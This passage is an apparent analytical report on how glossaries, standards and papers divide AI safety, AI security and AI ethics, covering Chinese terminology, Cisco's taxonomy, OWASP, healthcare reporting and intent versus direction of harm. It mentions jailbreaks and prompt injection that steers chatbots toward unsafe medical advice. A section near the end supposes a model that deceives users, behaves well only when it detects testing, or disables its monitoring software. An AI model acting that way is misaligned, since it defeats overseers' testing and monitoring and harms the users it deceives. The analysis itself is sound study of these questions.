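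Chinese specialists can still make distinctions by adding another word to *anquan*, as English speakers do with "cybersecurity". CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on governing AI *anquan* from a state research institute, contrasts AI *anquan* with the older fields of network *anquan* and data *anquan*. It describes AI's risks as more complex and harder to test for, and existing management methods as a poor fit. But the term "AI *anquan*" does not show whether the problem is an attack, an accident or a forbidden opinion.

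That ambiguity can also be useful. According to China Media Project, Matt Sheehan, one of the two analysts of version 2.0, thinks the vague definition of AI *anquan* has begun to include international concerns, especially about existential risks. A committee responsible for *anquan* can add loss of control to its work without first arguing that the subject belongs there. A broad term also leaves less room for disputes over whether safety or security specialists should handle jailbreaks. The EU code, by contrast, had to define AI models as possible insider threats to bring self-copying under security.

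*Anquan* is broad enough to cover long-term AI risks, but a committee can still leave them out of a standard. An early draft of the 2024 generative AI standard mentioned such risks, including AI deception and help with making biological weapons. When TC260 began turning the document into a national standard, the first draft left them out. CSET's *Translation Snapshot*, which reviewed the main generative AI standards as of December 2025, found that together they reflected the leadership's concern about output that the Party finds objectionable.

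## How do industry glossaries arrange the same terms?

Company and trade-body glossaries arrange these terms in conflicting ways. Some treat AI security as a part of AI safety, others treat safety as a part of security, and one gives "ethical AI" and "responsible AI" the same definition. These glossaries are voluntary, but they can affect organisations' purchases and contracts. HSCC's *AI Cyber Glossary* (2026), from a council of US healthcare organisations, warns that inconsistent terms create risk in procurement, vendor contracts and patient safety oversight.

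Some of these pages are also marketing. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, published its glossary entry on AI safety with an instruction to the writer still in it, including a note that a section was adjusted for "TOFU readers". TOFU stands for "top of the funnel", a marketing term for people who have only begun to look for a product. The definition may still be accurate, but its writer was probably not trying to settle the boundaries between AI safety and related fields.

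### Safety as the wider term

IBM's *What is AI safety?* defines safety as practices and principles that help AI benefit humanity and minimize harm. It lists six types of risk: bias, privacy, loss of control, existential risks, malicious misuse and cybersecurity. Its safety measures include encryption, access control and "ethical AI frameworks". IBM therefore places security and ethics within safety, as ways of achieving it.

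Later on the same page, IBM calls safety and security "related but distinct". It says safety deals with inherent problems and unintended consequences, while security protects AI systems from external threats. A jailbreak is a security problem under this distinction, although IBM lists it earlier on the page among the risks that safety measures address. Malicious misuse fits neither category well, because someone who uses a chatbot to run a disinformation campaign intends the result and poses no threat to the chatbot.

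Credo AI's *AI Safety* defines safety as making systems work as intended "without causing unintended harm", but includes the prevention of deliberate misuse. It also assigns reliable performance under adversarial conditions to safety, but adversarial attacks to security.

The two companies differ more over ethics. IBM lists ethical frameworks among its safety measures, whereas Credo AI calls ethics a "broader philosophical framework" and safety more operational. Credo AI describes the two as complementary, with ethical principles often informing what safety practices aim to achieve. It treats safety as a core pillar of AI governance rather than as a part of ethics.

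The *AI Glossary* from DXC, an IT services company, defines both "ethical AI" and "responsible AI" in one sentence as building and operating AI that is "safe, fair, transparent and secure" and that follows the law and the company's values. Under this definition, an insecure system cannot be ethical, even if its only fault is a software flaw that nobody knew about. It also uses the company's own values as a standard, although people who study AI ethics often want to judge those values too.

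### Security as the wider term

Joseph Thacker, who works in AI security, uses the opposite arrangement in his blog post *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues* (2023). He makes "AI security" the overarching term and puts alignment, safety and red teaming under it. He defines alignment as preventing AI "from killing us" and safety as preventing AI from saying harmful things, such as how to make a bomb.

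Thacker's definition of safety is much narrower than IBM's. It covers only what an AI system says, so it excludes an accident in which a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Such an accident does not obviously belong under alignment either.

Thacker had practical reasons for wanting clearer terms. Learners could not find material, job applicants could not tell what a post involved, and people argued because they were using the same word differently. But once "security" covered everything, the ordinary work of protecting systems needed new names. Thacker proposed three:

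- **AI application security** covers flaws in applications that use AI, often introduced when developers add functions to a model.
- **AI model security** covers model theft, data poisoning and attacks through suppliers.
- **AI project security** covers flaws in the frameworks and open-source projects that people use to run models.

IBM's page has the same problem in reverse. It uses "safety" for the whole field and also for the part that isn't security.

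### Cisco's two definitions

The networking company Cisco released a framework for AI security and AI safety in December 2025. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security as "ensuring AI accountability" and defending AI systems against unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. It defines AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values". This definition of safety includes most of what other sources call AI ethics.

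Definitions of security rarely include accountability. NIST, for example, pairs it with transparency and lists it separately from security. Chang and colleagues include it because AI agents act with permissions and access that people have given them. They argue that people must remain accountable for what these agents do, so an agent's actions have to be transparent, auditable and controllable.

If an agent uses an employee's login to delete a customer database, investigators need a record of who gave the instruction and what the agent did. Security teams already keep such records for human users, so including accountability in the definition of security is partly reasonable. But the employee may have given the agent the login willingly, and the agent may have misunderstood the request. In that case there was no attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use, so including accountability brings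 some accidents into security. It also makes transparency part of both safety and security, since the definition of safety explicitly includes it.

Chang and colleagues say they drew on the traditional principles of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but they name only integrity and availability in their definition. They presumably meant "unauthorised use" to cover confidentiality, because the framework's list of threats includes privacy violations and model theft.

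### How Cisco's taxonomy joins safety to security

The definitions put safety and security side by side, as "complementary dimensions" of one framework. The taxonomy arranges them differently. It has four levels, which run from an attacker's goal down to the exact steps of an attack:

| Level | What it describes | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the attacker wants | 19 | Goal hijacking |
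| Technique | How the attacker goes about it | 40 | Indirect prompt injection |
| Subtechnique | A variant of the technique | 112 | Disguising the hidden instructions |
| Procedure | The exact tools and steps | Not counted, because they change too quickly | A particular way of encoding text |

A separate safety list names 25 types of harmful content, from self-harm and hate speech to malware and leaked personal data. The taxonomy places all 25 under its fifteenth objective, as subtechniques of a single technique called "Harmful Content". They make up more than a fifth of the taxonomy's subtechniques.

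This creates a contradiction, because objectives are defined as attackers' goals, yet Chang and colleagues acknowledge that harmful outputs are "not necessarily the result of adversarial attacks". Hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, is therefore coded as a variant of an attack. So is "unauthorized medical advice", the closest match for the bromide case, which had no known attacker.

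The word "integrity" also has two meanings. In Cisco's definition of security, an AI system loses integrity when, for example, someone tampers with its training data. In the list of harmful content, "Integrity Compromise" is a group of safety problems that covers falsehoods and unqualified professional advice, including medical advice.

The list doesn't match the definition of safety very well either. The definition includes fairness, but none of the 25 types is bias. A hiring tool that ranks women lower produces no hate speech and may not fit any of the types. A fraudulent email fits at least two categories, "Scams and Deception" under harmful content and the generation of spam and scams under another objective, "System Misuse".

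A practical advantage of joining the lists is that testers can combine them. Chang and colleagues recommend checking whether various jailbreak methods can force a model to produce each type of harmful content. Five kinds of jailbreak and 25 types of content give 125 combinations. A team that tested only the jailbreaks might never learn which harms they lead to, and one that tested only plain requests would miss what a determined attacker could obtain. Lee and colleagues tested one such pairing, prompt injection with unsafe medical advice.

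Cisco's other descriptions of the framework emphasise security. Chang and colleagues shorten its name to "AI Security Framework". Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security* calls the two fields "inseparable" and describes the safety taxonomy as "embedded" in the framework. Chang's slide presentation *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* (2026) introduces the framework with only the definition of security. Axios' report on the release, *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025), picked out three threats, all of them attacks: prompt injection, jailbreaking and training data poisoning.

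Cisco also compared its framework with those of NIST, OWASP and MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues attacks. It gave its own framework full marks on all seven points, including "content safety", where it gave OWASP and MITRE a "No". Cisco has built the framework into a product, AI Defense, so it has an interest in the result. A security catalogue may also leave out content safety on purpose.

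### OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes the AI Exchange, an online guide to protecting AI systems. Its *AI Security Overview* divides responsible or trustworthy AI into four responsibilities: responsible use, performance, impartiality and security. Performance and impartiality describe how a system behaves when it is not under attack. For example, if a lender's model learned from old loan records to reject one ethnic group, that is a failure of impartiality, unless someone tampered with the records to produce that result, which makes it a failure of security.

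According to OWASP, a safe system needs sufficiently correct output, measures that limit the damage when the output is wrong, and security. Safety therefore depends partly on security, but neither field contains the other. Some measures serve both, such as human oversight and giving a model only the access it needs.

The AI Exchange does not cover attacks that people carry out *with* AI. OWASP regards them as a security concern but places them under responsible use because the AI system is not the target.

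Another OWASP project, the GenAI Security Project, separates safety from security less strictly than the AI Exchange does. OWASP's *Identifying and tackling the risks of Gen AI systems and applications* says the project deals with both "security and safety concerns". The project's 2026 list of the ten main risks of large language models includes misinformation, whereas the AI Exchange puts harm from hallucinations outside its scope. The project's glossary also counts cases where an AI system "causes unintended harm with security consequences" as cybersecurity incidents, so an incident does not require an attacker. The glossary has no entry for AI safety.

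OWASP's wording may have wider influence than that of most trade bodies. OWASP reports that its AI Exchange contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, the international standard on attacks against AI systems, and another 70 to a European standard for the AI Act.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for secure cloud computing, has changed its wording over time. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Huang, 2024), an article on its website, describes the two as distinct but interconnected, and bases security on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The alliance nevertheless named its main AI programme the *AI Safety Initiative*, and promises that it will help organisations use AI that is "safe, responsible, and compliant". But according to Pivot Point Security (2026), a consultancy, the initiative focused first on security and governance and was to cover safety later.

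The Cloud Security Alliance group behind the *AI Controls Framework* includes safety, privacy and transparency only "as far as they relate to" cybersecurity. In 2026 the alliance's new CSAI Foundation described its field as "AI security & safety". Britain's institute, by contrast, took the name "security" for work that the government had earlier defined as safety.

### Adverse events in healthcare

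HSCC's health glossary has no entry for AI safety. It instead defines an "adverse AI event" as one in which AI contributed to harming a patient, nearly harming one or putting one at risk. It defines AI cybersecurity as protecting AI systems from unauthorised access, manipulation, theft and disruption.

HSCC distinguishes the two terms by "causation rather than outcome", because an adverse event doesn't need an attacker. Yet it calls the adverse event the broader category for reporting, and lets hospitals log harm from a cyberattack as both. In practice the two overlap but neither contains the other, since the theft of a model may put no patient at risk.

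If a hospital's chatbot recommended a harmful dose, the frameworks would record it differently. Cisco's taxonomy has one code for the advice, whatever the cause, and another for prompt injection if there was any. OWASP would treat an ordinary mistake as a performance failure and a manipulated answer as a security failure. Under HSCC's definitions, both are adverse AI events, and the manipulated answer can also be logged as a cybersecurity event. HSCC's method would be the easiest for a hospital that wants to count every patient harmed, because both cases appear under one heading.

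The HSCC glossary borrows from the safety language healthcare used before AI. For instance, "algorithmovigilance" means monitoring AI systems in use for harmful effects, as pharmacovigilance does for drugs. This may be why HSCC did not need the term "AI safety".

Unlike DXC, HSCC gives ethical AI and responsible AI separate entries. It defines ethical AI as following "moral values and societal good", and responsible AI as involving good intentions and fair effects on customers and society. It defines trustworthy AI as reliable, transparent, fair, secure and in line with regulatory and ethical expectations, but doesn't include "safe". The omission may be an accident, but a hospital that copied this definition into a contract would be asking for a secure product without explicitly asking for a safe one.

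### The missing entry for sustainable AI

HSCC's glossary has no entry for sustainable AI. Neither does DXC's page on responsible AI and ethics, or the glossary of the Security Industry Association, whose field is physical security such as cameras and door access. The IBM and Credo AI pages on safety don't mention AI's environmental impact.

Cisco's types of harmful content include "Environmental Harm", but the list covers a model's inputs and outputs, not the electricity the model uses. OWASP counts damage to "society and ecosystems" as harm, so its idea of safety could in principle include pollution from a data centre, but its AI Exchange doesn't develop the point.

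The exception is the *Glossary of Terms* from the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research organisations. It defines sustainability as taking into account the environmental impact of AI systems, such as their carbon footprint and cooling water, "both now and for the future". It classes carbon footprint, speed and cost as "nonfunctional" qualities to measure, and safety as a functional one. Its entry for responsible AI calls it an umbrella term for safety, accountability and equitability, and does not mention the environment.

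The table compares eight of the sources. The last column covers only the page or document in question, since a company may define other terms elsewhere.

| Source | Date | Definition in brief | What contains what | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Undated | Safety: AI that benefits people and does as little harm as possible | Safety contains bias, privacy, misuse and cybersecurity, but a later passage separates security from it | Environmental impact |
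| DXC | Undated | Ethical AI and responsible AI: safe, fair, transparent and secure | Both umbrella terms contain safety and security | Any difference between "ethical" and "responsible"; sustainable AI |
| Credo AI | Undated | Safety: AI that works as intended without unintended harm | Ethics is broader than safety; safety contains fairness, privacy and misuse, and overlaps with security | Environmental impact |
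| Thacker | October 2023 | Security: the overarching term | Security contains alignment, safety and red teaming | Physical accidents; sustainable AI |
| Chang and colleagues | December 2025 | Security: accountability and protection from attack. Safety: ethical, fair and reliable behaviour | Side by side in the definitions; safety inside security in the taxonomy | Bias as a type of harm; AI's own use of energy |
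| OWASP | Continually updated | Security: protecting AI systems from attack | Responsible AI contains security; safety depends partly on security | Attacks made with AI |
| HSCC | April 2026 | AI cybersecurity: protection from attackers. Adverse AI event: harm or a near miss | The two overlap | AI safety; sustainable AI |
| AI Alliance | Undated | Responsible AI: safety, accountability and equitability | Responsible AI contains safety; sustainability has its own entry | Separate entries for AI safety and AI security |

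### Does an author's trade predict the arrangement?

The two sources that put safety under security come from security specialists. Chang, lead author on Cisco's framework, has almost two decades of experience in cybersecurity and AI security, and the team includes security engineers and threat researchers. IBM, Credo AI and DXC write for general business readers and use safety, ethics or responsibility as the broader term.

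Other security organisations don't follow the pattern. OWASP treats security as one of four responsibilities, and the Cloud Security Alliance put "safety" in the name of a programme that began with security. The Security Industry Association's glossary has entries for ethical AI and harms, but none for AI safety or AI security.

This sample is small and hand-picked, so it can only suggest a link between a source's trade and how it arranges the terms. It deliberately includes sources that disagree, so it cannot show how common each arrangement is.

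What a company sells could explain the pattern equally well. Cisco's AI Defense protects against both safety and security threats, so a single framework suits the product. Credo AI sells governance software and makes safety a pillar of governance. ActiveFence is known for detecting harmful online content, and its *The GenAI Safety & Security Glossary* describes safety in generative AI as preventing harmful, biased, false or unsafe outputs. Since security specialists tend to work for companies that sell security, these examples cannot show which explanation is right. A better test would draw glossaries at random and have readers classify each one without knowing who wrote it.

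## Should intent decide whether a problem is safety or security?

Intent helps in choosing methods, because accidents and attacks need different defences, but it is a poor test of whether a problem belongs to safety or security. A person's intent may remain unknown, and some people use AI to do harm without attacking any AI system. The main alternative criterion is the direction of the harm. Safety then covers harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security covers harm that the surroundings do to the system. Engineers used both criteria long before AI, and neither settles every case.

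### A checksum and a secret key

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security: Demystifying the Distinction and Boundaries*, divide the fields by intent. They call an AI system safe if it avoids "unintended harmful outcomes" for people, institutions and its surroundings, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as remaining "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", keeping confidentiality, integrity and availability intact when adversaries are present.

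Their example comes from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message that noise on the line may corrupt. She adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives. In a simplified version, the checksum is the sum of the digits, so Alice sends "pay 100" with the checksum 1. If noise changes the message to "pay 900", Bob gets 9 instead of 1 and rejects it.

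A checksum doesn't stop a thief who can alter the message on its way. The thief changes the amount to 900 and the checksum to 9, and Bob finds nothing wrong. To prevent this, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she calculates from the message and a key that only she and Bob have. The thief can still change the amount but can't produce a matching code without the key.

In both cases, Bob may act on a message that Alice didn't send. The harm is the same, but the remedy depends on whether noise or a thief caused it. Someone who treats the two as one problem might add a checksum, which guards only against noise, and believe it solves both.

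Lin and colleagues class wrong medical advice from a chatbot as a safety problem, for example, when limits in its training data cause the error. As far as anyone knows, the bromide case would also be a safety problem. They class prompt injection as a security problem, which covers the experiment in which Lee and colleagues used it to get models to recommend unsafe treatments.

The intent-based definition of security requires an adversary, an asset such as the model or its data, and a weakness in the AI system that the adversary can exploit. It therefore depends on the direction of the threat, from the adversary to the AI system, as well as on intent.

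### Direction and three other differences

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm. They call this the classical sense of the two words in work on critical systems, and note that the AI community instead uses "safety" as an umbrella term.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also starts from direction, but it compares the fields on four dimensions: what each protects, its threat model (its assumptions about where harm could come from), how it frames a problem, and governance and liability. Safety research has mostly assumed accidents, while security research has assumed an adversary.

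How seriously people take jailbreaks depends partly on what each field protects. Some critics argued that jailbreaks hardly matter because the bomb-making instructions that models gave were naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that a model's safeguard is a critical part of the system, so breaking it is a security failure even if the output is useless. Studying how safeguards break is also worthwhile because it prepares developers for models whose instructions would work, and the critics' argument gets weaker as models improve. But how urgently a company should fix a particular jailbreak still depends on the harm it could cause.

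Funders can separate safety from security even when the technical problem is the same. Qi and colleagues describe a US National Science Foundation programme on the safety of learning systems that excluded research on securing them against adversaries. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded that work under another programme. A researcher studying a fault that both accidents and attackers can trigger might have had to split the project in two.

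Liability may also depend on the label. Suppose two chatbots contribute to the same injury. One company had no safeguards, while the other had followed best practice but a user had bypassed its safeguards. Qi and colleagues think a US court could find the first company liable, but might decide that the user's attack broke the causal link between the second company and the injury. They stress that the law is unsettled. If they are right, a company has a financial reason to describe a harmful answer as the result of an attack.

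### A fault that appears once in a million inputs

How a field frames a problem has the largest effect on its methods. Qi and colleagues point out that even if a failure would happen by accident only once in a million times, an attacker may be able to exploit it every time.

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in a million ordinary inputs and receives ten million such inputs a day. On average, it gives ten dangerous answers a day by accident. An attacker who knows an input that triggers the fault gets a dangerous answer on every attempt, and by sending it 1,000 times in one day can cause as many failures as accidents cause in 100 days.

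The developers now find and remove 90% of the triggers, and the table shows what they gain. The last row assumes an attacker who doesn't know any triggers and tries 1,000 random ordinary inputs a second.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs that trigger the fault | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Accidental failures per day, on average | 10 | 1 |
| Success rate for an attacker who knows a remaining trigger | 100% | 100% |
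| Average time to find a trigger by blind search | About 17 minutes | About 2 hours 47 minutes |

For accidents, the fix is a great success. Against an attacker it buys about two and a half hours.

Work on accidents usually tries to minimise the expected loss, which is each failure's probability multiplied by the damage it does, added up over all failures. Work on attacks tries to minimise the largest loss that an adversary could cause. Qi and colleagues describe this as a minimax game, in which the defender chooses a system knowing that the attacker will then choose the worst input for it. If each dangerous answer does £100 of damage, the fix reduces the expected loss from £1,000 to £100 a day, but the worst-case loss from a single input is still £100.

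Safety engineers and security researchers also judge success differently. A safety engineer may accept a low failure rate, whereas security researchers often lose confidence in a defence once one attack gets past it. A team that thinks only about attackers may wrongly discard a cheap filter that prevents most accidents. If it looks only at average failure rates, it may wrongly trust that filter to stop criminals.

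Labels on AI-generated text illustrate both mistakes. Developers can build a watermark, a statistical pattern that software can detect, into the text a model writes. The watermark works well when nobody tries to remove it, but a determined person can reword the text until the pattern disappears. Qi and colleagues warn that policymakers write rules suited to the first situation and expect them to work in the second.

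### Five cases under both criteria

The table applies each criterion to five cases. The middle column uses Lin and colleagues' definitions, and the last column uses direction as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it. The classifications follow from the wording of the criteria, and some are open to dispute.

| Case | By intent | By direction |
|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a model | Security | Security, if the safeguard counts as part of the system; also safety if the output harms someone |
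| Hidden instructions divert a model (prompt injection) | Security | Security for the diversion; safety for any harm that the model then does |
| Someone poisons the training data | Security | Security for the damage to the model; safety for any harm that the model then does |
| A thief copies the model's weights | Security | Security; also safety if the copy harms someone |
| A model deceives its users, and nobody has attacked it | Safety, if only people can be adversaries | Safety |

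The criteria classify the start of all four attacks the same way but classify the consequences differently. If hidden instructions lead a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose, the intent criterion puts everything from the instructions to the patient's injury under security, because someone meant it to happen. The direction criterion puts the diverted model under security and the patient's injury under safety.

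Lin and colleagues don't strictly separate safety from security by intent. They call an attacker's hijacking of a self-driving car a security breach and the resulting crash a safety failure. But they define safety as avoiding *unintended* harm, and the attacker intended the crash. Their example fits this definition only if "unintended" means unintended by the developers, which the definition doesn't specify.

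Problems caused by corrupted training data can also be hard to classify by intent. Suppose a medical model learned from records in which thousands of doses were wrong by a factor of ten. Judged by intent, this is a security problem if a saboteur changed the doses and a safety problem if a clerk exported the file with the wrong units. The model behaves identically in both cases, and its developers may never learn which happened.

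### Curious users, plain requests and accidental leaks

Some users try to break a safeguard out of curiosity, without meaning to hurt anyone. Qi and colleagues call this a grey area and mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed after members of the public fed it provocative messages. Lin and colleagues describe adversaries as malicious, which would exclude these users, but they also include anyone pursuing "unauthorized objectives", which probably covers making a chatbot swear.

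The earlier arithmetic suggests that malice should not decide whether a problem is safety or security. Suppose a curious user finds a trigger and posts it online as a joke, and 50,000 people try it that day. The chatbot gives 50,000 dangerous answers instead of the expected ten, though none of these people meant any harm. The estimate fails because people are choosing the input that causes the fault. Their motives would matter a great deal to a court, but they don't affect the estimate.

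Misuse without an attack is harder to classify. When a fraudster asks a chatbot for a convincing email and gets one, the harm is deliberate, so it is not obviously an "unintended" outcome. But nobody has attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations. Read strictly, the definitions by Lin and colleagues therefore exclude the case from both fields. Elsewhere in their paper, they put deliberate misuse under security, including the use of chatbots to produce disinformation or malicious code. The direction of harm gives a clearer answer. The case is one of safety because the system has helped to harm someone outside it.

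Other comparisons list misuse under both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) includes "foreseeable misuse" among the sources of safety risk and "misuse" among the sources of security risk. This division could work if safety covers the mistakes that designers should expect from ordinary users, but chatbot designers can foresee deliberate misuse, such as fraud, just as easily.

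Whether misuse counts as a safety or a security problem matters because reducing unintended harm can make misuse worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that future AI agents with general intelligence could be catastrophic if their goals conflict with ours, but that well-aligned agents would also create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a criminal user wants. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this, but that many current ones plausibly increase the risk. A team that handles only unintended harm could therefore report progress while the total danger grows.

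If an employee publishes a model's weights by mistake, the leak fails the intent test for security because nobody attacked the system. It doesn't clearly fit the definition of safety either, because the AI system didn't cause anything. If problems are classified by whether the harm comes from the system or is done to it, the leak belongs to security, and the EU's code of practice also treats it that way.

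### When the model is the adversary

In the last row of the table, both criteria lead to safety, but this agreement depends on Lin and colleagues treating misaligned objectives as a failure without malice. The adversaries they list are all human: hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classifies risks by who the adversary is. In misuse, the adversary is the user. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which takes actions that it "knows the developer didn't intend". Mistakes have no adversary. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among many people and systems, with no single one at fault. If an AI system can be an adversary, a model that deliberately deceives its users could count as a security problem under the intent criterion.

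Calling a model's behaviour intentional need not imply that the model is conscious. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications and records the cause of each risk separately from the intent. A risk counts as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The cause can be a person or an AI system, so the scheme allows for intentional harm by an AI system.

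Developers should also test differently if a model might be deceptive. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass a million random checks and still deceive real users. As with the shared trigger, the failures are not random, so a low failure rate in testing is weak evidence. Developers then need methods designed for an adversary, even if they still call the work safety.

Such a model is also hard to classify by the direction of harm. If the model switches off the software that monitors it, the system has damaged itself, and the harm doesn't cross the boundary between the system and its surroundings. Someone could draw the boundary around the monitoring software alone, which would make the model an outside attacker. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that drawing the boundary too narrowly, around the algorithm or the equipment, is a cause of failure in complex systems. They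 want it to include the people involved in delivering a service. With a boundary that wide, a user who jailbreaks a model may also be inside the system. Classifying by intent or by direction therefore depends on a prior decision about whose intent counts or where the boundary lies.

### Khlaaf's objection to "unintended harm"

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) separates safety from security by the direction of harm, and criticises AI researchers for treating alignment as safety. In engineering, a system requirement states what a system must do to satisfy somebody's intent or needs. Khlaaf argues that alignment is such a requirement, because it concerns whether a system does what people want. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to others, even when it works exactly as intended.

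Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car about to turn. The system requirement is that the car move into the correct lane. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, slow down or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Braking at that rate reduces speed by about 7 kilometres per hour every second. A car that met only the system requirement could reach the correct lane by forcing a motorcyclist to brake sharply.

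The objection also applies to definitions based on unintended harm. Suppose an insurer builds a system to reject as many claims as possible, and it rejects valid ones, as the insurer wanted. The harm is intended and nobody has attacked the system, so Lin and colleagues' definitions make it neither a safety problem nor a security problem. It could be a safety problem under Khlaaf's definition, which includes harm that arises from the intent itself and counts money among the assets to protect.

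Khlaaf concludes that alignment should not count as part of safety, which goes further than the argument supports. The car example shows that a system can meet its requirements and still be unsafe, but the same feature can be both a requirement and a protection. Brakes are an example, and so is a model's refusal to help build a weapon, if its developer wants it to refuse. Alignment and safety would then overlap, which is consistent with Khlaaf's main point that even a well-intentioned system needs a separate risk assessment.

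Khlaaf also criticises developers for borrowing security methods to look for harmful outputs. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers often use the term for trying inputs until a model produces something harmful. Khlaaf considers this safety work and would call it boundary testing or stress testing. A company may find hundreds of harmful outputs through such testing without learning whether its staff would notice an attack.

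### The case for dropping the line

Khlaaf wants safety assessments to consider attackers. A threat can count as one type of hazard, so an assessment that starts from possible harms can include the attacks that would lead to them. Leveson, in *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, goes further and uses one definition of safety for both fields. It covers any undesired and unplanned events, "inadvertent and intentional", that lead to a loss such as injury, property damage, pollution or a damaged reputation. Leveson also defines hazards and vulnerabilities in the same way, as states of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions around it.

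The best argument against using intent to separate safety from security is that the same safeguard can work whatever the cause, and designers control the system but not the motives of the people who use it. For a hospital chatbot that suggests doses, the loss to prevent is a patient receiving too much of a drug, and the dangerous state is an excessive dose reaching a nurse without a check. An outdated drug table, a typing error or hidden instructions could all lead to that state. A separate program that blocks any dose above a fixed limit helps in every case, without anyone having to work out the cause first, and would also help if the model itself were deceptive.

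But the designers still have to consider attackers when they decide how far to trust the check. Suppose the chatbot suggests an excessive dose once in 1,000 cases, and the check independently misses one in 1,000 of those. An excessive dose then gets through by accident once in a million cases. This figure assumes that the two failures are independent. An attacker who can both divert the chatbot and raise the limit in the checking program can cause both failures together and get an excessive dose through every time.

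An assessment that starts from harm to patients can also miss some security problems. A thief who copies the hospital's model harms no patient, so an assessment of dangerous doses might leave out the theft. Leveson's broad idea of loss would include it as damage to the business, but only if the assessors think to list it.

Zhao defends the distinction by comparing it to medicine, where doctors need separate words for causes, symptoms and treatments even though the three are closely connected. Zhao proposes that Chinese keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保), a word associated with guarding and protection, for security. Laws and standards would keep their official titles.

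Zhao's example is a self-driving car whose maker claims to have dealt with every dangerous situation it has identified. An attacker gets a false software update past the car's checks and changes how its sensors interpret the road. A security failure has now made the maker's safety claim wrong. If reviewers see only an "*anquan* problem", they may ask for a longer list of dangerous situations and never ask how the company verifies its updates. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often using one word for both safety and security misleads reviewers.

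Medical devices provide some evidence. Qi and colleagues note that US manufacturers already had to manage risks under safety rules, yet in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. In 2022 Congress passed legislation requiring them to do so. A general duty to manage risk had apparently not been enough. This supports naming attackers explicitly, but it is weaker support for keeping safety and security as separate fields, because a single combined assessment could also name attackers.

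AI developers may have had the same blind spot. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on a large language model and found "safety" 299 times. They found "security" five times, never in a discussion of attacks on AI. Word counts are a crude measure, since a report can discuss jailbreaks under "safety". But Qi and colleagues also found that such reports seldom included a systematic examination of the models' weaknesses to attack.

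Organisations can avoid some of these disputes by recording causes and harms separately. Slattery and colleagues do this with two classifications, one for what causes a risk and one for the area of life it affects. The hospital could record that hidden instructions diverted its chatbot, that someone planted them deliberately, and that a patient received too much of a drug. Separate records would also avoid the contradiction in Cisco's taxonomy, which codes harmful content as an attack even when no attack occurred. They can't supply missing facts, however. For 21% of the risks that Slattery and colleagues coded, the cause was either unclear or an interaction between people and AI.

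## Is AI ethics part of AI safety, or a separate field?

AI ethics is entirely part of AI safety only if safety means preventing every kind of harm from AI and every ethical wrong counts as a harm. Under narrower definitions, the two overlap. The people who work on them form partly separate communities, which have argued for years over whether future catastrophes or present injustices deserve more attention. Two large studies of research papers have tried to measure how separate these communities are, but some of their best-known figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

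### Ethics as a part of safety

*What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), argues for the broadest definition of AI safety, in which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and using AI. Work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy would then belong to AI safety just as much as work on AI-assisted terrorism.

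Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend this definition but don't claim that safety researchers already follow it. They write that many researchers would accept it if asked, but in practice treat bias and privacy as marginal and talk as if safety meant preventing catastrophes caused by future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the boundary matters because it affects who works together, whose research people take seriously and which experts join political discussions. For example, a government may not invite fairness researchers to a meeting on AI safety if it doesn't regard them as safety experts.

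Some ethical questions about AI are not about harm from AI. Suppose a hospital group introduces a diagnostic model only in its richest district. Nobody gets worse care than before, but patients elsewhere could fairly complain. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could call the missed benefit a harm, but they would need an ethical theory of what the group owes its patients. Ethicists also ask whether AI systems could themselves deserve moral consideration, which concerns harm done *to* AI. So even on this broad definition, safety and ethics overlap heavily, but neither clearly contains the other.

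### Raji and Dobbe's sociotechnical view

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe also widen the definition of safety, but they start from real failures. They object that Amodei and colleagues, in their 2016 paper, judge an accident by what the designer intended.

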